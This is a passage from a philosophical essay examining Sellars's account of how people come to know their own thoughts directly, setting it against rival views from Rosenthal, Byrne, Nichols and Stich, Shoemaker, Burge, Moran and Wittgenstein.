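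Knappik therefore takes Sellars to mean that Dick must be in a position to know the premises. A man standing in his kitchen is in a position to know how many cups are on the table, even if he has not counted them. Likewise, Dick need not have any belief about his meta-thought until someone asks about it. The question will then normally prompt the further thought he needs to answer it.

This reading removes the need for infinitely many beliefs, but it still seems to require an unlimited ability. Most people lose track after three or four rounds of "the thought has occurred to me that the thought has occurred to me", and nobody could manage the twentieth. Sellars can reply that no real challenge goes that far. He holds that inquiry is rational because it "can put any claim in jeopardy, though not all at once". On this view Dick has to be able to answer the doubts people actually raise, but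 not every doubt someone could construct by repeating the same step.

### Children and ordinary adults

A five-year-old who says "I'm thinking about my birthday" seems to know what she is thinking. She has probably never considered whether her rationality is impaired, and may not have the concept of rationality. Knappik accepts that Sellars's account looks too demanding here, and suggests that it may be enough for the second premise to be true, even if the child doesn't know it.

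Taking this change much further would remove Sellars's own reason for excluding the parrot. If it were also enough for the child's reports to be reliable, whether or not she knew they were, she would no longer have to recognise their authority. Brandom's reason would still apply, because the child understands what it is to think about a birthday and the parrot does not.

Sellars might instead say that the child does know, in a rough way, that her reports are reliable. Suppose her father says, "You were half asleep when you told me that," and she agrees that she may have been muddled. She treats what she says when she is awake as more trustworthy, much as John distrusts what he says about ties under electric light. But this defence can't rest on practical know-how alone, because Sellars insists in section 36 that observational knowledge requires knowing general facts. The child's response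 could be a sign of either the know-how or the knowledge. Brandom's version is easier to apply to her because it requires a practical grasp of reasons, which children can acquire gradually.

Sellars put more weight on reliability when he wrote about real children. In the 1975 passages that Maitra quotes, he takes thoughts to be short-term tendencies to say things, and suggests that parents who know a child well can train her to respond reliably to her own. He asks whether the reliability of these responses would not be "the core of the explanation" of how people know directly what they are thinking. A child could have this reliability before she could defend her reports.

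The inference also sounds unlike anything adults say. If a man is asked how he knows he is thinking about rain, he will probably reply that he is simply aware of it. He will not say that the thought that he was thinking about rain had occurred to him. Knappik calls this a natural worry but not a decisive one. If the man's awareness is a claim, such as "It seems to me that I am thinking about rain", it is very close to the first premise and may need support itself. Sellars sometimes worded the premise in a similar way, as "I am under the impression that I am thinking that p." If the awareness is not a claim, Sellars would say that it cannot justify one, but this will persuade only readers who already accept Sellars's argument against the Given.

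### Authority that depends on a record

Dick's reports have authority on this account because they are usually right. Garfield says that people have privileged access to their thoughts only in a "pragmatic" sense. What people say about themselves is more reliable than what others say about them, and it needs revising less often. But in any particular case, a person can be wrong about what they are thinking while someone else is right.

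The people in the story would need a way to discover that Dick is more reliable than they are. As in the virus illustration, they can't discover this from the evidence they usually go by, so they have to note what he says and wait for more evidence. Suppose Dick is staring at the hills. Tom infers that Dick is thinking about the clouds, but Dick says he is thinking that his brother should be home by now. A minute later, before anyone has told him what Dick said, Dick's young son says that his father has been asking all morning when his uncle will be back. This evidence supports Dick, and Tom did not have it when he guessed.

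One case proves little, so the community would have to keep count. Only the cases in which Dick and Tom disagree show which of them is more reliable. In the earlier illustration with 100 trials, Dick and his trainer disagreed 26 times, and Dick was right in 18 of those cases. Later evidence can reveal this even if it is imperfect. If it is right 90% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to anyone else's, it will on average support Dick in 17 of the 26 disagreements. If it were no better than a coin toss, it would on average support him in 13.

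If Dick says that he is thinking about his brother and then goes to look for him, he may be acting to fit what he has just said. The son's remark is better evidence because Dick made his enquiries before he gave his report. Evidence that shares Tom's mistakes is worse than no evidence. If everyone assumes that people who look at the hills are thinking about the weather, asking more neighbours will only increase the number who disagree with Dick.

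Once Dick has a good record, his neighbours can reasonably take his word unless they have a particular reason to doubt it. They may stop relying on his reports when he has a fever, or on a subject where his record is poor, such as a rival. His record also helps Dick meet Sellars's demand that he recognise the authority of his own reports, because he can cite it if someone asks why they should believe him.

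Maitra separates such questions of authority from the question of access. She argues that the directness of self-knowledge concerns how people make and justify claims about their own minds, and does not settle how certain those claims are. For example, a man may report directly that he believes his team will win when he only hopes it will. She adds that a claim made without inference may still need support from other claims, and on her reading Sellars holds that self-reports are claims of this kind.

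For Maitra, the privilege of self-knowledge consists solely in this direct access. Direct access alone gives Tom no reason to believe Dick. Dick might report his thoughts directly and be right only 60% of the time, while Tom's inferences about them were right 80% of the time. Dick would still have direct access, but when the two disagreed, their neighbours would do better to believe Tom.

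## Whether training can explain direct access

Sellars writes in section 59 that once people can use Jones's theory on each other, it is "but a short step" to using it on themselves. The step is short as long as they infer their own thoughts from their own behaviour, but learning to report thoughts without observing any behaviour is a longer one. Sellars says it "now turns out" that people can be trained to do this, and asks, without answering, "need it have?"

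Practice usually makes people faster at what they already do. A doctor who has seen many cases of measles recognises the rash at a glance, but she still has to see it. Likewise, if Dick practises inferring thoughts from behaviour, he should become quicker at reading behaviour. In Garfield's retelling, people become so good at these inferences that they can report their thoughts without observing themselves, but skill at an inference does not explain how someone can do without its premises.

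Triplett and deVries disagree about much of the essay, but their joint commentary of 2000, which they quote in their dialogue, calls this step "troublingly mysterious". They regard it as a gap in the explanation, not as a sign that the story is incoherent.

Their comparison with Jupiter's moons doesn't explain how training could give Dick direct access to his thoughts. Light from the moons was already reaching the astronomer's eye, and he only had to learn what he was seeing. Rosenthal (2025), in *Thought, consciousness, and the given*, offers the example of genes, which biologists first posited to explain heredity and later saw through microscopes. Dick has no comparable new instrument for observing his thoughts, and Sellars does not say what gives him access to them instead.

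### Tripodi's objection

Tripodi argues that Sellars relied on behaviourist psychology in two places and that one of them ruins his story. The other is his account of how adults teach children words by rewarding the right responses. Tripodi considers this bad psychology, and cites Paul Bloom's finding that even fourteen-month-olds bring complex conceptual and social abilities to learning a word. But this account doesn't damage the story, because the story only has to be possible and its people can already speak when it begins.

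Dick's training is the case that threatens Sellars's account. It produces conditioned links between Dick's thoughts and his meta-thoughts (his thoughts about those thoughts). Tripodi argues that someone with only such links would not know his thoughts as ordinary people know theirs. If Tripodi is right, Sellars has explained something less than the self-knowledge he set out to explain.

One of Tripodi's reasons is that people can report a thought the first time they have it. Suppose Jones uses applause to condition Dick to respond to the thought that the sun is rising with the meta-thought "I am thinking that the sun is rising." This wouldn't teach Dick to do the same with the thought that the carpet is green, so he would need separate training for that, and the training would never end. With 200 nouns and 100 adjectives, Dick can have 20,000 thoughts as simple as "The carpet is green." If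 each took ten rounds of applause, Jones would have to applaud 200,000 times.

This rules out training that proceeds one thought at a time. But people also learn patterns from examples. An English-speaking child who has heard "walked" and "jumped" adds the same ending to new verbs, and even says "goed", which no adult taught her. Dick could similarly learn from a few dozen examples to put "I am thinking that" in front of whatever he is ready to say. Tripodi has still found a weakness in Sellars's account, because the link between thought and report must carry over the content of any thought, and conditioned responses alone do not explain how it does.

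Tripodi's other main reason concerns justification. He borrows the philosopher John McDowell's distinction between two ways knowledge can be non-inferential. It is psychologically non-inferential if the person reached it without intermediate steps, and epistemologically non-inferential if its justification is not an inference. Tripodi imagines a teenager who presses button 1 for his favourite channel so often that he comes to press it whenever he turns on the television, even when he wants to watch something else. He no longer reasons before pressing it, but he has no good reason to press it either.

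Dick has reasons for what he says about his thoughts, but Tripodi objects that they all rest on behaviour, which is the only evidence anyone in the story has for Jones's theory or for the success of the training. If someone asks an ordinary person what right she has to say that she is thinking about rain, she can answer that she has such a thought. Tripodi concludes that Dick's knowledge is non-inferential only in the psychological sense, while ordinary self-knowledge is non-inferential in both senses.

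This objection confuses the evidence for a method with the grounds for a particular result. Tripodi would accept that a woman's reason for calling a tie green is that she sees it, although she also relies on what she has learned about lighting. Similarly, Dick's report need not be an inference just because there is behavioural evidence for Jones's theory. Dick can give the same reason for his report as an ordinary person would, that he has such a thought. A thought can be someone's reason for saying that she has it only if she is somehow aware of it, and the dispute is about how people become aware of their thoughts.

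The story therefore does not depend on conditioning in particular. It needs some causal route from thought to report that does not pass through observed behaviour and does not require Dick to have recognised the thought already. Peters (2018) describes how such a route could develop for beliefs. On his account, people use the same resources they use to infer what others believe, but when they apply these to themselves they acquire a non-inferential method. An inborn mechanism that becomes active only once a person has the concept of a thought would also work, though self-knowledge would then depend less on training.

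### Exchanging one sentence for another

Rosenthal offers a more detailed account of the route. He is known for the theory that a thought is conscious when the person also has a thought about having it, one that seems to them to arise directly. He calls this second thought a higher-order thought, and it corresponds to Sellars's meta-thought. Rosenthal agrees that practice at self-observation might only make self-observation easier. He proposes that Dick gets into a different habit, that of treating two sentences as interchangeable:

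1. Dick can say "It's raining." Once he has learned Jones's theory he can also say "I think it's raining", at first on the evidence of his behaviour.
2. These sentences are true under different conditions, but the circumstances in which it is appropriate to say them are roughly the same.
3. On Jones's theory, anyone who says that it is raining has a thought with that content. As Dick gets used to the theory, this becomes second nature. Whenever he says "It's raining", he could as readily say "I think it's raining."
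4. On the same theory, "I think it's raining" expresses the thought that one thinks so. Dick therefore has this meta-thought, and he has not observed himself to get it.
5. Dick is often inclined to say something but keeps quiet. An inclination to say "It's raining" brings with it an inclination to say "I think it's raining", so he has meta-thoughts about many of his silent thoughts too.

The second step depends on the difference between what makes a sentence true and what makes a sincere speaker willing to say it:

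| Weather | What Dick thinks | "It's raining" | "I think it's raining" | What he could sincerely say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | It's raining | True | True | Either |
| Dry | It's raining | False | True | Either |
| Wet | It's dry | True | False | Neither |
| Dry | It's dry | False | False | Neither |

Whether Dick is willing to say "It's raining" or "I think it's raining" depends on what he thinks, regardless of the weather. So if he says "I think it's raining" whenever he is willing to say "It's raining", he will be right about what he thinks even when he is wrong about the rain.

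According to Rosenthal, people will inevitably gain direct access to their thoughts if the exchange becomes second nature, and he thinks using Jones's theory on oneself would almost certainly have that result. If it did not become second nature, they would have thoughts without direct access to them. He accepts that the thoughts of infants and animals, who cannot describe thoughts, are probably never conscious.

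If he is right, Jones's applause may help Dick, but Dick doesn't need it. The account also answers Tripodi's objection about new thoughts, because the exchange works for any sentence Dick can say, including one he has never said before.

The fourth step claims too much. Someone who says that today is Monday could as readily have said that tomorrow is Tuesday, but he may not have thought about tomorrow at all. Likewise, Dick may be ready to say "I think it's raining" without having the thought it would express. The argument shows that he is ready to have the meta-thought, not that he has it every time he speaks. Rosenthal needs more than this, since he holds that thoughts people put into words are always conscious. But it is enough for Sellars on Knappik's milder reading, where the meta-thought comes when the question arises.

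"I think" normally states a standing belief, whereas "I am thinking" reports the passing thoughts that Sellars wanted to explain. The difference matters little when Dick speaks, because on Jones's theory a sincere remark comes from a thought he is having then. It matters more when he is silent, because he is disposed to say countless things if asked.

Sellars's view of thoughts as short-term tendencies to say things, which he also puts forward in *Meaning as Functional Classification*, suggests a way to narrow this down. Dick's silent meta-thoughts would then have to depend on what he is about to say, not on everything he would say if asked.

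### Looking at the world to learn about oneself

The British philosopher Gareth Evans had made a related observation in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). If someone asks a woman whether she thinks there will be a third world war, she considers the same things she would consider if asked whether there will be one. She thinks about armies and treaties rather than examining her own mind. Philosophers call this transparency, because she seems to look through the question about her mind to a question about the world.

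Alex Byrne developed the observation into a theory on which people infer "I believe that it's raining" from "It's raining." Rain is poor evidence that any particular person believes it is raining, but Byrne argues that nobody can reason from a premise without believing it. Anyone who draws the conclusion this way therefore has the belief, even if it isn't raining. According to *Eyes Directed Outward* (2020), a discussion of his book on the subject, Byrne extends the approach to perception, sensation, desire, intention, emotion, memory, imagination and thought, and in each case the person starts from a premise about the world.

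Byrne and Rosenthal both explain how Dick can get from the weather to a claim about himself without observing his own behaviour. They also explain why Tom, who may see the rain just as clearly, can't safely conclude from it that Dick thinks it is raining. They disagree about whether Dick infers the claim. If Byrne is right, people know their own beliefs by inference after all, although not the kind that Jones taught.

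Gwynne (2020) contrasts Byrne with Richard Moran and Matthew Boyle, who accept transparency but reject his inference. They connect transparency with rational agency. On their view, people can learn what they believe by considering the subject matter itself, because they form their beliefs by making up their minds.

*Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge* illustrates Boyle's worry with a pundit who predicts a third world war. When someone asks how she knows that she believes this, she replies that her judgements usually express her beliefs, so her judgement is good evidence that she has the belief. Boyle's response to such a report is "I should demand to speak to the believer herself." The pundit's answer closely resembles the trans-level inference that Sellars expects Dick to be able to give. The inference may be sound, but a person who had nothing else to say would be treating her beliefs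 as if they were someone else's. On Rosenthal's account, Dick can also point to the sky if Tom challenges him, because whatever makes him willing to say "It's raining" also makes him willing to say "I think it's raining".

People can find out what they think about a question by looking at the world, but this helps less with what they were thinking just before the question was asked. If a friend asks the woman at the bus stop what was on her mind, she can look at the clouds again and form an opinion about the rain. But she may have been thinking about her sister, and she can't learn that by looking at the clouds.

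### Desires, doubts and idle thoughts

Rosenthal states his argument for assertions, but one could try to extend it to desires and doubts, since he takes these to be inner causes of speech too. Dick might replace "If only it would rain!" with "I want it to rain", and "Will it rain?" with "I wonder whether it will rain." Garfield similarly notes that "I hope that it will rain" can be a way of saying "Would that it were so."

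For desires, replacing an exclamation with a self-report may work better than asking a question about the world. Garfield mentions someone on a diet who wants chocolate cake for dessert but hopes not to get any. If she asks herself whether having the cake would be good, she will answer no, and may wrongly conclude that she doesn't want it. She could still sigh "Oh, for some cake!" and replace that with "I want some cake." Byrne's guarantee for beliefs also doesn't extend to desires, because a person can believe that something would be good without wanting it.

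Idle thoughts are harder to explain. A man crossing a bridge may say, "I was just thinking that the bridge would collapse, but of course it won't." He was never willing to assert that it would collapse, so he had no assertion to exchange. Sellars could set some of these cases aside, since a thought in his sense is a case of thinking that something is so. But people report such passing ideas as easily as their opinions. Garfield thinks that the speaker of such a remark responds directly to an inner state, without inferring it, and uses a concept derived from the concept of belief. This describes the ability to report idle thoughts but doesn't explain it.

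Thoughts that people keep to themselves raise a further problem. In the dialogue by Triplett and deVries, Triplett imagines a man who lives before Jones and loves a woman who has rejected him, but is too ashamed to tell anyone. Triplett argues that the man would notice his obsessive thoughts without help from Jones. DeVries replies that he might understand them only as conflicting dispositions to act.

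The same man tests Rosenthal's view that a thought is more likely to be conscious the more strongly a person is disposed to express it. The lover is determined never to speak, yet his thoughts about the woman are hard to ignore. Rosenthal could reply that the man has to restrain himself because he is so strongly inclined to speak. This is plausible for a lover, but less so for a man who notices that his sock has slipped, has no wish to mention it, and could still say afterwards that he had been thinking about it.

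Rosenthal says his argument does not apply to sensations, and he gives a different explanation of why they are conscious. An animal has to work out which sights and sounds come from the same object. He thinks this requires thoughts about its own sensory states, which it could have without language. But Sellars holds that people notice their impressions only after they learn a language for them. So even if Rosenthal is right about thoughts, he has not explained how Jones could train people to report their impressions.

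### Voicing a belief and judging that one has it

The exchange of sentences also fails for beliefs that people do not want to admit. Garfield describes a man who says he has realised that he believes his father wants to kill him, because nothing else explains his own behaviour. Before this discovery, the man would have denied that his father wanted to kill him, so if he had answered the question about his belief by considering his father, he would have wrongly denied having the belief.

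Garfield uses such cases to distinguish two uses of "I believe". In the ordinary use, a speaker voices a belief. Someone who says "I believe that snow is white" could say "Snow is white" and make much the same claim. In the rarer use, a speaker judges that they have a belief, as the man does about his father. He goes by the evidence, as he would when judging what another person believes. Garfield adds that others do not defer to the speaker in the usual way in these cases, so first-person authority is weakest when someone is most obviously studying their own mind.

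The distinction helps to explain the philosopher G. E. Moore's puzzle about why "It's raining and I don't believe it" sounds absurd, although both halves could be true. On Garfield's account, the sentence is absurd if the speaker is voicing beliefs, because they take back the first half by saying the second, but it is consistent if the second half is a judgement they reached by observing themselves.

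This is a difficulty for Rosenthal, since the two sentences in his argument may be interchangeable only because "I think" adds so little. Garfield says that people who use "I think" to voice a belief are usually not talking about an inner state. If so, Dick could get used to saying "I think it's raining" without having any thoughts about his thoughts, much as people put "I'm afraid" in front of bad news without reporting fear.

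Rosenthal can answer that Dick learned the sentence from Jones as a description of a person, and that he still understands it that way. Dick's later remarks will show whether he does. If the rain turns out to be a neighbour watering a roof, Dick should withdraw "It's raining" but still maintain that he thought it was raining. A speaker who uses "I think" only to soften a remark has no reason to do this.

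## Views on which self-knowledge is not a trained skill

Sellars and Rosenthal explain Dick's direct access to his thoughts differently, but both assume that he learned what a thought is from a theory about other people. Chisholm believed that the people in the story must have had the concept of a thought before Jones came along. In a letter to Sellars quoted by Rosenthal, Chisholm suggested that if these people gave "just a little bit of thought" to their statements about what words mean, they would see that those statements entail statements about what speakers think.

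### Whether talk of meaning is already talk of thoughts

Chisholm later argued in *The Primacy of the Intentional* that the German word "Pferd" refers to horses only insofar as people use it to express thoughts about horses. On this view, a parrot that makes the same sound refers to nothing, because it isn't expressing a thought about horses.

Sellars agrees that speech depends on thoughts, but not that people have to understand thoughts before they can understand speech. Water boils because of what its molecules do, but people could recognise boiling water long before anyone had heard of molecules. Rosenthal accuses the American philosopher John Searle, who shares Chisholm's view, of overlooking this difference. Rosenthal adds that people find out what others think largely from what they say, so they must be able to understand a remark before they know the thought behind it.

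Rosenthal also explains why Chisholm's claim seems obvious. In Jones's theory, remarks express thoughts, so anyone who has grown up with the theory will pass from "He said it's raining, and meant it" to "He thinks it's raining" without noticing a step. If Sellars is right, modern readers should find the entailment obvious, so its obviousness doesn't count against him.

A more specific challenge to Sellars comes from the British philosopher Paul Grice, who explained what a speaker means in terms of what the speaker intends a hearer to believe or do. Intentions are mental states, so if Grice is right, Jones's people could not have understood what speakers mean before they had concepts of mental states. Rosenthal objects that a liar wants to be believed just as an honest speaker does, so Grice has to say that both mean the same thing. In Rosenthal's view, the liar only pretends to mean something.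 Many people would say instead that the liar means what he says, and that what he says is false.

Sellars does not have to settle what liars mean. Jones needs a model for thoughts, and he has one if his people know roughly which remarks follow from which, what people tend to say when they see rain, and what they do after saying it. To prove the story circular, Chisholm would have to show that even this knowledge involves the concept of a thought. He asserts this in the letters but does not prove it.

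### Acquaintance with conscious states

Other philosophers start from consciousness. Bertrand Russell used the word "acquaintance" for direct awareness of a thing, without any inference or any knowledge of truths about it. Gertler, in *Renewed Acquaintance*, defends a more modest version of his view. She asks readers to pinch themselves gently and attend to how it feels. She holds that some of the judgements people can make in this way have three features:

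- What makes the judgement true is directly tied to it, and not merely by cause and effect.
- Its justification depends only on the person's conscious states at the time.
- It has stronger justification than any judgement about the world that lacks the first two features.

Gertler suggests that the first feature is possible because the pain itself can be part of what the person judges. In the same way, a colour card with a dab of paint on it shows a colour by containing it, whereas a written description refers to a colour that is not on the page. She claims only that some judgements are like this. Such judgements may be rare, and people may often be wrong about their experiences in other cases, so examples of error do not refute her.

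Gertler limits her defence to felt states such as pain. In *The Phenomenology of Cognition*, Pitt (2004) argues that conscious thoughts have a feeling too. People can normally tell, without inference, which thought they are consciously thinking. He argues that they could not do so unless each thought felt different from every other thought and from every other kind of conscious state. What it is like to think that it is raining must therefore differ from what it is like to think that it is snowing. To draw attention to this feeling, he compares reading a sentence with and without understanding it. Pitt does not claim that people are infallible about their thoughts. But if he is right, the woman at the bus stop can tell what she is thinking from what it is like to think it, without a trained response.

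Sellars would answer that being aware of something is different from being aware of it as the kind of thing it is. In lectures published in 1981, which Rosenthal quotes, he described the failure to see this as perhaps the most basic form of the myth of the Given. In this form, the myth is that the world's categories impose themselves on the mind "as a seal imposes an image on melted wax". Even if the woman's thought has a distinctive feel, that feel does not give her the concept of a thought.

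Rosenthal also argues that someone who had learned what thoughts are only from how her own felt would have no reason to regard her thoughts and other people's as states of the same kind. She would know other people's thoughts as states that lead them to speak and act, but the feel of her own thoughts wouldn't show her what they cause.

One response is that acquaintance does not involve classifying anything. According to Pitt's *Acquaintance and Phenomenal Concepts*, knowing what an experience is like is simply having it consciously, which takes no concepts. Sellars could accept that such acquaintance exists but deny that it is the knowledge in dispute. When the woman tells her friend that she was thinking about rain, she makes a claim that could be false, and she needs concepts to make it. Gertler's proposal leaves a similar gap, because even if the pain itself fills the blank in "I feel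 ___", the person must still recognise it as pain before they can tell anyone what they feel.

A further objection to the 2004 argument about thoughts, from Levine, another philosopher of mind, is that it assumes that thoughts have a special feel, which is what it is supposed to establish. Sellars's account shows how people might report their thoughts without such a feel. If each thought leads to a report with the same content, Dick will report his thoughts about rain correctly whether or not they feel different from his thoughts about snow.

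A defender of acquaintance can reply that such reports would seem to Dick like lucky guesses. His reports of the kidney virus probably would, but people's knowledge of their own thoughts doesn't seem like guessing. Knappik takes seriously the related worry that people seem to have direct knowledge only of their conscious thoughts, and learn only by inference about the unconscious steps that psychologists describe. Sellars can't explain this difference by how conscious thoughts feel, because he denied that thoughts have any felt quality.

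Knappik proposes to add Rosenthal's theory of consciousness to Sellars's account. The meta-thought that gives Dick knowledge of his thought would then also make the thought conscious. Consciousness and self-knowledge would go together because of this shared source, and neither would be the basis of the other. A follower of Sellars who accepts this has to give up the claim that thoughts have no felt quality. Knappik thinks this is a minor concession, since Sellars made the claim because he thought such a quality would resist physical explanation, and Rosenthal's theory is meant to provide that explanation.

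Acquaintance is a more serious rival to Sellars's account of sensations. In his dialogue with deVries, Triplett imagines how Jones would have had to discover hunger. Jones notices that he does not go hunting after chewing a certain leaf, although he has not eaten for a long time, and that he hunts eagerly after chewing a certain root, although he has just had a meal. He infers that some episode inside him must be causing this. Triplett finds it incredible that people who had been hungry for generations would have needed this inference.

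DeVries replies that people without the concept of hunger as an inner state could still say that someone was acting as if he had gone without food. He also argues that sensations normally direct attention to the world, and that attending to them takes practice, as it does for wine tasters. But Triplett's best case is someone stuck indoors by bad weather, hungry for hours and unable to do anything about it, who has plenty of time to notice the feeling. DeVries has made it plausible that people could get by without the concept, but it is harder to believe that none of them would have formed it.

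### An inborn monitor

Dick's direct reports might also depend on a mechanism that everyone is born with. Nichols and Stich (2004), in *Reading One's Own Mind*, propose one. They assume that believing something means storing a representation of it in the mind in a particular way, and they call this way of storing it the "Belief Box". The box stands for the role that beliefs play and not for a place in the brain. The mechanism works as follows:

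1. The Belief Box contains the representation "It is raining."
2. Something activates the monitor, which copies the representation.
3. The monitor puts the copy into the frame "I believe that ___".
4. It places the result, "I believe that it is raining", in the Belief Box.

The monitor does the same for desires, intentions and imaginings, using other frames. It can run only when something activates it, because if it copied every belief, it would also copy its own output, then the copy of that output, and so on without end.

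Nichols and Stich argue for the monitor partly by rejecting an alternative, the view that people know their own minds by applying the theory they use to understand others. They argue that if the theory relied on observed behaviour, people sitting still could not say what they were thinking. If it instead relied on information about the mental states themselves, the theory would be unnecessary, since that information would already be enough for people to know what they were thinking.

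They trace this view to Sellars's 1956 essay, but their argument applies only to the stage of his story when Dick still infers his thoughts from his behaviour. Sellars agrees that once Dick is trained, the thought itself leads to the report. The remaining dispute is whether people are born with this connection or acquire it.

The monitor improves on Sellars's account in one respect. Tripodi objected that conditioning would have to connect each thought with its own report. The monitor works by copying, so it can handle any belief, including one the person has never had before. It will also get the content right unless the copying fails, although it could still report a desire as a belief.

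If people have such a monitor from birth, Sellars was wrong to suppose that training creates the connection, and Knappik remarks that there would be no need to speculate about what the training involves. Children could also have silent beliefs about their beliefs before anyone had taught them to talk about their minds. Other parts of the account would be unaffected. Sellars's argument that self-knowledge could be learned does not depend on how people actually acquired it. People's behaviour would still be evidence of what they believe, and the monitor could still malfunction.

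Sellars's claim about concepts might survive too. Nichols and Stich think the monitor starts to work well before children can reason about mental states. At first, a child can infer very little from "I believe that it is raining". She can't yet conclude, for example, that she will take an umbrella because she believes it. Nichols and Stich are willing to accept that her representation does not yet mean what the adult sentence means. They suggest writing it as "I bel that it is raining", where "bel" comes to mean "believe" only as she learns what follows from believing something. On Brandom's view of reports, a child at this stage is rather like the parrot that says "red". She responds reliably to her own beliefs, but she may need to learn from other people before her response becomes knowledge.

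Less of Sellars's account would be correct if children were also born with the concept of belief. Nichols and Stich take no position on how much of people's theory of mind is inborn. Rosenthal says that without independent support, an appeal to inborn concepts is just "a colorful way of saying we have no explanation". This is a fair complaint about concepts, but it does not apply to the monitor, which offers a simple, testable explanation. If people are born with a monitor, children should be able to detect their own mental states early, even if they have trouble detecting other people's. Psychologists have tested this prediction.

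The proposal fits beliefs better than it fits the episodes that interested Sellars. For example, it isn't clear which box would hold the idle thought that a bridge might collapse. Nichols and Stich suggest a separate set of monitors for perceptions, because they doubt that a perceptual experience is simply a representation that a mechanism could copy into a sentence. They say they have no idea how these monitors would work in detail.

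### Whether a rational creature could be blind to its own mind

Sellars explains self-knowledge by a trained response, and his scientific rivals explain it by a monitor. Both explanations connect a person's thoughts causally to their self-ascriptions. Shoemaker and Burge argued that a causal connection cannot be what makes self-knowledge possible. If they are right, both explanations are wrong for the same reason.

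Shoemaker's argument, as Knappik presents it, begins with the fact that any causal connection can break. If self-knowledge depended on one, a person could be fully rational and yet have no direct knowledge of their own mind, a condition Shoemaker called self-blindness. He argued that self-blindness is impossible because, like Sellars, he held that rationality requires self-knowledge. He concluded that certain mental states are by nature ones that a rational person is aware of having, and that the state and the awareness of it are not two separate things.

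Shoemaker supported this by imagining a self-blind man who is intelligent and has the concept of belief. This man would see that Moore's sentence, "It's raining and I don't believe it," is absurd. He would realise that he should say he believes it is raining whenever he is willing to say it is raining. He would also see why it is useful to tell others what he believes when he needs their help. Soon he would act in every way like someone who knows his own beliefs, and Shoemaker saw no reason to deny that he did know them.

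Knappik answers on Sellars's behalf that if the causal connection broke down, the person's rationality would break down too. Sellars said much the same in his letter of 8 December 1961, where he described ceasing to form suitable meta-thoughts as a way of losing one's reason. A connection can be essential and still be causal. Nobody can stay conscious for long without a supply of blood to the brain, but it doesn't follow that the blood supply is part of what a thought is.

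This reply creates a difficulty for Sellars's own story. After Dick learns Jones's theory but before he is trained, he has the concept of a thought but can apply it to himself only by inference. He is then self-blind in Shoemaker's sense, although he is rational enough to understand and use a new theory. Sellars's best defence is that Dick already knows directly what he is saying and is disposed to say, and can correct his thinking by correcting his words. On this defence, rationality requires some direct self-knowledge, but not direct knowledge of thoughts.

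The imagined man may help Sellars. He moves from "It's raining" to "I believe it's raining" by the same exchange of sentences that Rosenthal uses to explain how Dick gains direct access. Shoemaker took the case to show that nobody could be both rational and self-blind, but it can equally well show how a rational person who began without self-knowledge would soon acquire it.

### Errors that would excuse a person from thinking again

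Burge's argument starts from how people use self-knowledge. Suppose a man plans to catch the six o'clock train on a Sunday, then notices that he believes no trains run on Sundays. He has an immediate reason to think again. Burge argues that he would not have one if his beliefs and his awareness of them were connected only causally. He might then make what Burge calls a brute error, a mistake about his own mind that is no fault in his thinking, just as a person with good eyes can see an illusion. He could always excuse himself by saying that perhaps he doesn't believe that no trains run on Sundays. Since people can't normally excuse themselves in this way, Burge concludes that the connection must be conceptual and not merely causal.

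Knappik replies that, as people learn to reason critically, they may learn to treat an apparent fault in their thinking as a reason to correct it, without first asking whether they have misread their own minds. They will sometimes ascribe to themselves a fault they do not have. But Sellars holds that rational people's self-ascriptions are reliable, so such mistakes should be too rare to do much harm.

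One could object that Knappik has explained why people follow this policy, but not why it is reasonable. The example suggests that it is reasonable even for someone who knows that brute errors occur. If the man thinks again, he will look at the timetable. He loses a minute if he never had the belief about Sundays, but if he did have it and ignored the conflict, he may miss his train. People do sometimes use the excuse, for example when they wonder whether they really believe something or have only got used to saying it.

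Burge also described a self-fulfilling kind of self-knowledge that leaves no room for brute error. Knappik notes that Sellars had set this kind aside as trivial decades earlier. Maitra draws on the philosopher Paul Boghossian's objection that if self-knowledge is automatically correct, having it is no achievement, because getting something right is an achievement only if one could have got it wrong. Maitra thinks this gives an advantage to Sellars, who treats self-knowledge as something that people can justify and can also get wrong.

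### Making up one's mind

In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran connects self-knowledge with responsibility. A juror settles whether she believes that the defendant is guilty by making up her mind about the case, and she has authority over the answer because it is hers to decide. The man in Garfield's example infers from his own behaviour that he believes his father wants to kill him. He has discovered a fact about himself, but he hasn't made up his mind that his father wants to kill him. For Moran, this kind of self-knowledge is a sign that something has gone wrong, even if it is accurate.

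This explains, as Sellars's account does not, why a neighbour who kept perfect records of the juror's behaviour could not reach her verdict for her, even though he might predict it more reliably than she could. Moran's view still requires training. A child has to learn to weigh reasons, and to answer a question about her beliefs by considering the subject itself. She also needs the concept of belief before she can go from "He's guilty" to "I believe he's guilty."

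Making up one's mind doesn't always settle what one believes. A man may study the accident figures, conclude that flying is safe, and still cancel his ticket each time because he is sure the plane will crash. His conclusions are normally a good guide to his beliefs, but this one is not. Moran can say that the man has failed as a rational agent, but other people have reason to accept what someone says they believe only if such failures are uncommon. Authority over beliefs therefore depends partly on reliability. People also don't make up their minds to have most of the passing thoughts that Sellars set out to explain.

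### Voicing a state

Wittgenstein challenged the assumption that people report anything when they talk about their own states. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he suggests how a child might learn the word "pain". The child hurts himself and cries, and adults teach him exclamations and, later, sentences. Saying "I am in pain" then replaces crying and, like crying, does not describe the pain. Wittgenstein adds that a person cannot say "I know I am in pain", except perhaps as a joke, because there is nothing for the person to find out.

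The simplest form of this view, which treats "I am in pain" as equivalent to a groan, has trouble explaining how people use the sentence. A person can say "If I am in pain tomorrow, I'll stay at home", but a groan can't follow the word "if". A doctor who says that the patient is not in pain contradicts what the patient said, but nobody can contradict a groan. Dorit Bar-On, in *Speaking My Mind* (2004), avoids these problems by distinguishing the act of saying "I am in pain" from the sentence itself. The act can express pain as directly as a groan does, while the sentence states that the speaker is in pain and is true or false.

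Wittgenstein's and Sellars's accounts are closer than this contrast between expressing and reporting suggests. Wittgenstein's child and Sellars's Dick both learn from adults, and neither examines their own state before speaking. In the 1975 lecture that Maitra quotes, Sellars says that people can know what they think by "literally hearing" themselves think. On this view, when someone says candidly, "I've just missed my bus", the remark is the thought itself, spoken aloud.

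Sellars and Rosenthal hold that a remark such as "I'm thinking that I've missed my bus" comes from a meta-thought, which could be mistaken. On the expressive view, it can instead come straight from the thought about the bus, without any judgement about oneself. This explains well why it sounds odd to ask people how they know they are in pain. Asking implies that they found out by investigating, when they did not. On Sellars's account, the question is legitimate but hard for most people to answer.

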